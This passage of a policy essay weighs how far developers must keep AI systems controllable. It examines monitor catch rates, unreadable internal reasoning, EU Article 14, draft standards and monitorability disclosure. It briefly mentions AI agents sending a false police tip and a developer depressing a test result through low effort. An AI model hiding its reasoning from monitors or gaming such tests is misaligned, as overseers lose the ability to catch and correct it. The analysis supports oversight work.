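If complete control is impossible, some risk always remains. Yampolskiy thinks the most dangerous systems therefore can't be considered safe, because where human existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". The reasoning is that small risks add up, as they did over repeated rounds of supervision. With a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, the chance of getting through five centuries without one is less than 1%.

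This conclusion depends on the risk staying the same. Suppose instead that supervision improves so that the risk halves every year, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on. The total chance of catastrophe, over all future time, is then at most

1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%

A permanent risk of catastrophe does not have to add up to certain disaster. If the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, it never reaches zero, so control is never complete, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is at least 98%. Halving the risk every year would be very hard, especially while AI systems become more capable, and a 2% risk is still a terrible gamble with everybody's life.

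Yampolskiy concedes that people could trade some of a system's capability for control, and that such a system could be very beneficial with only "a limited degree of risk". Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on how quickly supervisors improve compared with the systems they supervise, which people have to measure.

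## What the words 'to the extent possible' require

If complete control over an advanced AI system is impossible, no developer could fulfil a duty to provide it, so any workable duty needs a limit. The 2017 Japanese draft sets one by encouraging developers to check that supervision is effective "to the extent possible" given the technologies they adopt. How much this requires of developers depends on whether they may treat those technologies as fixed.

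On a *best-effort reading*, the developer may choose any technology but has to supervise it as well as that technology allows. On a *fit-for-use reading*, the duty also covers the choice of technology. The developer has to pick one that people can supervise well enough for the job, or limit the job until they can.

Let *m*(*t*) be the largest share of dangerous failures that supervision can stop in time with technology *t*, and *r*(*u*) the share it must stop for use *u* to be acceptably safe. The two duties are then:

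- best effort: achieve *m*(*t*)
- fit for use: choose *t* and *u* so that *m*(*t*) ≥ *r*(*u*)

In practice, the two readings differ only when the best possible supervision of a system is not good enough for a given use. The developer can still meet the best-effort duty by doing its best, but the fit-for-use duty requires it to withhold the system from that use.

### One unreadable model, two jobs

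Suppose a company has built a model that does most of its reasoning in internal states nobody can read. Supervisors can see its commands and outputs and can switch it off. A museum wants the model to write captions for 50,000 old photographs. A water company wants it to run a town's treatment works, including setting the chlorine dose and operating the pumps.

A wrong caption does little harm, and a curator can correct it without knowing why the model mistook a tram for a bus. Supervision therefore has little harm to prevent, so *r*(*u*) is close to zero and both readings permit the use.

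This is true only while the model just writes captions. If the museum later gives it access to donors' bank details, *r*(*u*) rises. The fit-for-use reading then requires someone to reassess whether the supervision is good enough, while the best-effort reading does not, because the technology is the same.

The waterworks is a harder case. Suppose the model would make a dangerous mistake about once every 1,000 days without supervision, and the town will accept one every 100,000 days. Supervision then has to stop 99% of them. Monitors that check just the model's commands stop only 90%, because some dangerous changes look like routine adjustments.

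On the best-effort reading, a company that installs these monitors has done its duty, and the town can expect a dangerous mistake about every 27 years. On the fit-for-use reading, the company is not allowed to supply the system as it stands. It could switch to a model that reasons in text, if that lets the monitors catch 99% of mistakes, or put a simple controller in front of the pumps that blocks any dose outside fixed limits. If the controller stops 95% of the mistakes that the monitors miss, 0.5% of all mistakes get through, or one about every 550 years. The company could also have the model recommend doses to an engineer, although the experiments on approval requests give little reason to expect that to work.

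The fit-for-use reading therefore allows unreadable reasoning in dangerous work only if something else makes up for it. The bigger difficulty is that a real company would not know these percentages. Unreadable reasoning lowers *m*(*t*) and also makes it harder to estimate, because investigators have less evidence of what the monitors missed. The water company might believe that its monitors stop 90% of dangerous mistakes when they actually stop 60%.

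### What the drafters probably meant

The wording of the 2017 draft partly supports each reading. In its comment on transparency, the Conference toward AI Network Society asked for explainability within a reasonable scope, given the characteristics of the technologies "and their use". The comment on controllability does not mention use. If the omission was deliberate, the drafters meant the limit to depend on the technology alone, which favours the best-effort reading.

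In the comment on safety, however, the qualifier "to the extent possible" applies to work that requires changing the design. The Conference encouraged developers to work on *intrinsic safety*, which means reducing a basic source of danger, such as the kinetic energy of a robot's moving parts, rather than adding a device such as an automatic brake. A developer can do this by building a lighter or slower robot. The drafters evidently did not think that the phrase always treats the design as fixed.

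The text slightly favours the best-effort reading, mainly because the Conference also wanted to protect developers' freedom to choose their techniques. But the English version is a tentative translation, so a missing phrase is weak evidence. No court will settle the matter either, since the draft was never binding. It is more useful to ask which reading makes the better rule.

### The case for best effort

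The argument from *technological neutrality* starts from the Conference's fourth basic philosophy, that guidelines should not hinder research based on particular techniques. In 2017 nobody knew which techniques would turn out to be useful or safe. A rule that steers developers away from unreadable reasoning might keep the field tied to today's designs, even though a later discovery might make internal states easier to read than text.

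This is a good argument against a rule that names a technique, but a weaker one against a rule that names a result. A speed limit is neutral between petrol and electric cars, even if one kind can exceed it more easily. Similarly, a waterworks could require any supplier to show that supervision stops 99% of dangerous mistakes, and let the supplier decide how.

The same philosophy includes a warning against placing an *excessive burden* on developers. Readable reasoning costs money; one design needs an estimated 17% more training compute. Whether that burden is excessive depends on the benefit. It would be worth paying 17% more to protect a town's drinking water, but not to make museum captions easier to supervise.

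British safety law has long used a similar qualifier, "reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when an unsupported roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that this is narrower than "physically possible". The mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and could leave the risk alone only if these were grossly disproportionate to it. Applied to AI, this test would demand more of a developer than the best-effort reading, because the developer would also have to weigh the cost of choosing another technology. It would still be more lenient than the fit-for-use reading, since a developer could release an inadequately supervised system if the cost of every remedy was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

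The most serious argument for best effort is the risk of losing AI's benefits. The *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), the latest version of the Japanese ministries' merged document, warn that too many measures might inhibit the use of AI or reduce its benefits. Suppose an unreadable model that detects sepsis would save 30 more patients a year than the best readable one, but its weaker supervision would lead to two deaths a year. A hospital that rejected the model to keep better supervision would have 28 more deaths a year.

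A defender of the fit-for-use reading can accept this and take the benefits into account when setting *r*(*u*). But the estimate of two deaths is the least reliable number in the comparison, because it depends on knowing how the model fails, which weak supervision makes hard to discover. If the true figure could be anything from zero to a hundred, the hospital has much less reason to be confident. The hospital might also get most of the benefit by using the model as an extra alarm while doctors examine patients as before.

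### The case for fitness for use

The main objection to the best-effort reading is that it gives the lightest duty to the least controllable systems. For example, two suppliers might bid for the waterworks. The first offers a model that reasons in text, so it has to pay for monitors that read the text and for people to review their alerts. The second offers a model whose reasoning nobody can read. Under this reading, the second supplier doesn't have to monitor the reasoning because it can't, so it can bid lower with a design that makes the town less safe.

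Customers and courts would help correct this, but only partly. A careful water company would prefer the readable model, but it may not know how a model's architecture affects supervision. Courts may make a supplier pay damages only after it has caused an accident. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body that includes several leading AI developers, acknowledges that technical and commercial pressures could end the ability to monitor written reasoning.

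The Frontier Model Forum's recommendation falls between the two readings. It says that, "all else equal", developers should prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, at least until other methods give similar insight into a model. All else is seldom equal, because developers adopt a new architecture to gain some advantage. However, the Forum also suggests that, to preserve monitorability, a developer might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. It adds that other considerations may override its recommendations, and it does not set a level of risk at which they may not do so.

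The level of supervision an AI system needs depends on the stakes of its use. Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring written reasoning could become increasingly important as AI systems enter higher-stakes settings. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025), one of the researchers behind the best-known argument for such monitoring, recommends considering measures of monitorability when deciding how to train and deploy models. A developer who follows this advice would know roughly how well people can supervise a model before deciding where to sell it.

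In practice, a developer often can't know *r*(*u*), because it trains a general-purpose model before the museum and the water company decide to use it. The ministries' 2026 guidelines offer a way to divide the work. They distinguish between developers who build AI systems, providers who turn them into services, and businesses that use them, though one company may have more than one of these roles. The developer could measure *m*(*t*) and publish it, and the provider and the water company could then decide whether it is high enough. This doesn't work if the developer keeps the measurement to itself, or if it publishes the model's weights and has no further say in who uses the model.

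The fit-for-use reading seems the better rule for dangerous uses, because it is the only one under which poor supervision counts against a system. For harmless uses, it requires so little that the choice of reading hardly matters. For many uses in between, nobody has worked out how good supervision needs to be, and the test from the coal mine may be the most a regulator can apply.

### How current texts treat feasibility

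Besides the Japanese guidelines, the main texts are Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act and two draft standards. European standards bodies are preparing prEN 18229-3, which appears in Germany's catalogue as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The international draft is ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025).

| Text | Latest status | Force |
|---|---|---|
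| *AI Guidelines for Business*, version 1.2 | Published 31 March 2026 | Non-binding |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products | Binding |
| prEN 18229-3 | Draft of August 2026, with public comments closed on 7 October | Voluntary, but meant to help companies comply with the Act |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Draft of November 2025, with public comments closed on 16 February 2026 | Voluntary guidance |

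#### Japan

The Japanese ministries recommend a *risk-based approach*, in which a business estimates how likely and serious the possible harm is and matches its measures to that risk. Unlike the 2017 comment on controllability, this approach ties the effort required to how the system is used. The museum could do very little, while the water company would have to do a lot.

Matching measures to risk is still a weaker requirement than the fit-for-use reading. A water company could take the strongest measures possible with an unreadable model, call them proportionate to a high risk, and go ahead. To rule this out, the business would also have to accept that some risks are too high for the measures available. The ministries rely on voluntary effort, partly because they think that detailed rules might inhibit innovation and that laws lag behind the technology. The main sanction they mention is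 that a business may lose commercial opportunities if society considers its efforts insufficient.

#### The European Union

Article 14 is much closer to the fit-for-use reading. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state.

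In Article 14, the words "when technically feasible" apply only to oversight measures that the provider builds into the system. Other measures can be carried out by the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. If the supplier of the waterworks model can't build in a measure, it can specify one for the water company to carry out instead. People must still be able to oversee the system effectively, so if neither company can achieve that, the system doesn't comply.

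The requirement that providers enable oversight "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves more room for argument. A supplier might contend that reading the model's reasoning would be neither appropriate nor proportionate. That argument would have some merit, because Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not mention written reasoning. The unreadable model could meet this requirement if the dose limits and monitors were good enough. Its use as a safety component in a town's water supply would be on the Act's high-risk list. Article 14 would not apply to the museum's captions.

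The deployer's duties also include choosing competent people with the authority to oversee the system, and suspending its use if risks or malfunctions arise, according to VDE, a German electrical engineering association. A water company that uses a model to dose chlorine, for example, can safely suspend it only if the company has kept another way to dose the chlorine.

Companies have had to prepare for these duties while the timetable kept changing. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of Europe's standards organisations, announced exceptional and temporary measures to speed up work on the supporting standards. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers practical recommendations until those standards are ready. At that time human oversight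 was still one of three subjects in the first part of the planned European standard, but it now has a separate part.

#### The draft standards

The contents list of prEN 18229-3 shows that its drafters expect people to be unable to intervene in some systems in time. DIN lists a clause called "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" between one on reaction times and one on overload, all in the part on risk management. This placement suggests that a provider that declares intervention infeasible must still deal with the consequences as a risk.

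The draft divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review afterwards. When a system acts too fast for people to intervene, review afterwards is the easiest to keep, but it can't prevent the harm it examines. A standard that accepted it as a full substitute for the other two would bring the best-effort reading back into European practice. A further clause, "Limitations on residual risk", might prevent this. It comes under the measures that a provider leaves to the deployer, so it probably limits how much risk a provider can pass on to a deployer such as the water company.

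According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British catalogue entry for the same draft, the standard is mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. These are the organisations that a rule about choosing technology should address.

ISO/IEC 42105, which is draft guidance, covers human control and monitoring of AI systems in all types of organisation and extends the specification that defines controllability. A British proposal for a controllability standard, published by BSI, shows how engineers in this tradition approach feasibility. Under the proposal, a person should be able to take over control within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, with as little interruption as possible to both sides of the handover. A system that no person can take over within those limits fails the test, however advanced its technology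 is.

#### Checking compliance

A regulator can check best effort largely with a list that covers whether the system has a log, an alarm and a stop function. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes checklists as a straightforward way to check compliance with Article 14, but says they may fall short of the Act's aim of reducing risk. It also points out that such a list has no natural end, because someone could add requirements on the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift, and then on ever finer details.

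The fit-for-use reading needs an empirical test, because *m*(*t*) depends on how often supervision works. For the waterworks, an inspector could feed dangerous settings into a simulator and count how many the staff and monitors stop. This is more expensive than a checklist, and the result applies only to the kinds of danger the inspector thought of. But a system can have every item on the checklist and still fail the test, as Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts showed.

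### Telling outsiders about the architecture

A customer can compare *m*(*t*) with *r*(*u*) only if the developer reveals how well people can supervise the model. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (10 September 2026) would have AI companies disclose this in three ways.

Companies would regularly report how much reasoning their architectures could hide. Redwood suggests measuring this by opaque serial depth, the longest stretch of computation that contains nothing people can read. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. Companies would also disclose whether agents exchange internal states or store shared memories in them, because opaque serial depth can understate the reasoning hidden this way.

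Companies would also publish their evidence on how monitorability varies between architectures and training methods, perhaps every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report to the public.

Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design is still easy enough to monitor, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. The company would also give some idea of how much it is investing in the risky designs, such as the rough share of its research computing that goes to them.

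This proposal is valuable because customers, regulators and other researchers would learn about an unreadable model in time to object, although it would not stop a company from building one. Including prototypes is important because it would give them that information earlier. As Redwood notes, a company can abandon a design more cheaply early in its research than after building products on it.

#### The argument from accountability

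Another reason for openness is legal. In *Suspicious Minds* (November 2026), O'Keefe and Winter argued that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that progress in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". They were writing after a summer of incidents that included the attack on Hugging Face and a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department.

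Suppose an AI agent sends the police a false tip, and they want to know who is to blame. If the agent's written reasoning shows that a user told it to send the tip, they will suspect the user. If it shows that the agent thought the police department was part of an exercise, they will look at whoever designed the exercise. If nobody can read the reasoning, they may have only the tip and a record that the agent sent it, which fits both explanations.

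The law could make the company that runs an agent pay for any harm the agent causes, regardless of why it acted. This would compensate victims and give companies a reason to avoid systems they can't supervise. It works less well when a developer, a provider and a customer all contributed to the harm and each blames the others. It also doesn't help anyone find what to repair. An agent's written reasoning can mislead investigators too, so they should treat it as evidence, not as a definitive account of why the agent acted.

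The accountability argument is convincing for agents that can do serious harm. But the principle that capability must never come at the expense of scrutability, taken literally, is stricter than the fit-for-use reading. It would rule out even the model that writes the museum's captions if a more readable one existed, although few people would want an investigation when a caption mislabels a tram.

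#### Cost and trade secrets

Developers can object that disclosure would be burdensome. Outside experts would need staff, computing time and access to many internal models, and a review every six months might delay research. The burden would be heaviest for a company that tries many designs. Redwood's proposal limits it by excluding models well behind the frontier and letting verifiers rely on interviews with employees, backed by a way for staff to report false statements. A company already has to know its model's architecture to train it, so calculating depth should take little work compared with the outside experiments.

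Trade secrets are a more serious objection. The 2017 Japanese draft already makes a concession to them in a footnote, which states that the principle of transparency does not require developers to disclose algorithms, source code or training data. Redwood concedes that its proposal would mean sharing some intellectual property, but considers this strongly in the public interest and would let companies redact what they publish.

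How much a company would reveal to competitors depends on the result. Redwood suggests reporting a model's depth as a multiple of the depth of some openly available model. If a company reported "twice as deep", a competitor could not tell whether the new model had twice as many layers or ran the same layers twice. Reporting "a thousand times as deep" would reveal much more, because every competitor would learn that the company had succeeded in building a model that does long, unreadable reasoning, which is also the result the public would most need to know.

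Companies that want to keep the architecture secret could disclose its effects instead. Redwood suggests comparing a model's overall ability with its ability when it isn't allowed to write out any reasoning. Suppose a 10-point overall gain in earlier models usually came with a 4-point gain without written reasoning. If a new design adds 10 points overall and 12 without written reasoning, outsiders have reason to worry, even if they don't know how the design works. A developer could still make the new model look safer by putting little effort into the test without written reasoning, so outside experts would have to check that the test showed what the model can do.

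The Frontier Model Forum separately objects to publishing the chains of thought themselves. If the public could read them, developers would come under pressure to make them look presentable, which could make them less useful to monitors. This is a good reason to keep raw reasoning private or show it only to inspectors, but it doesn't justify hiding whether the model has to write its reasoning down at all.
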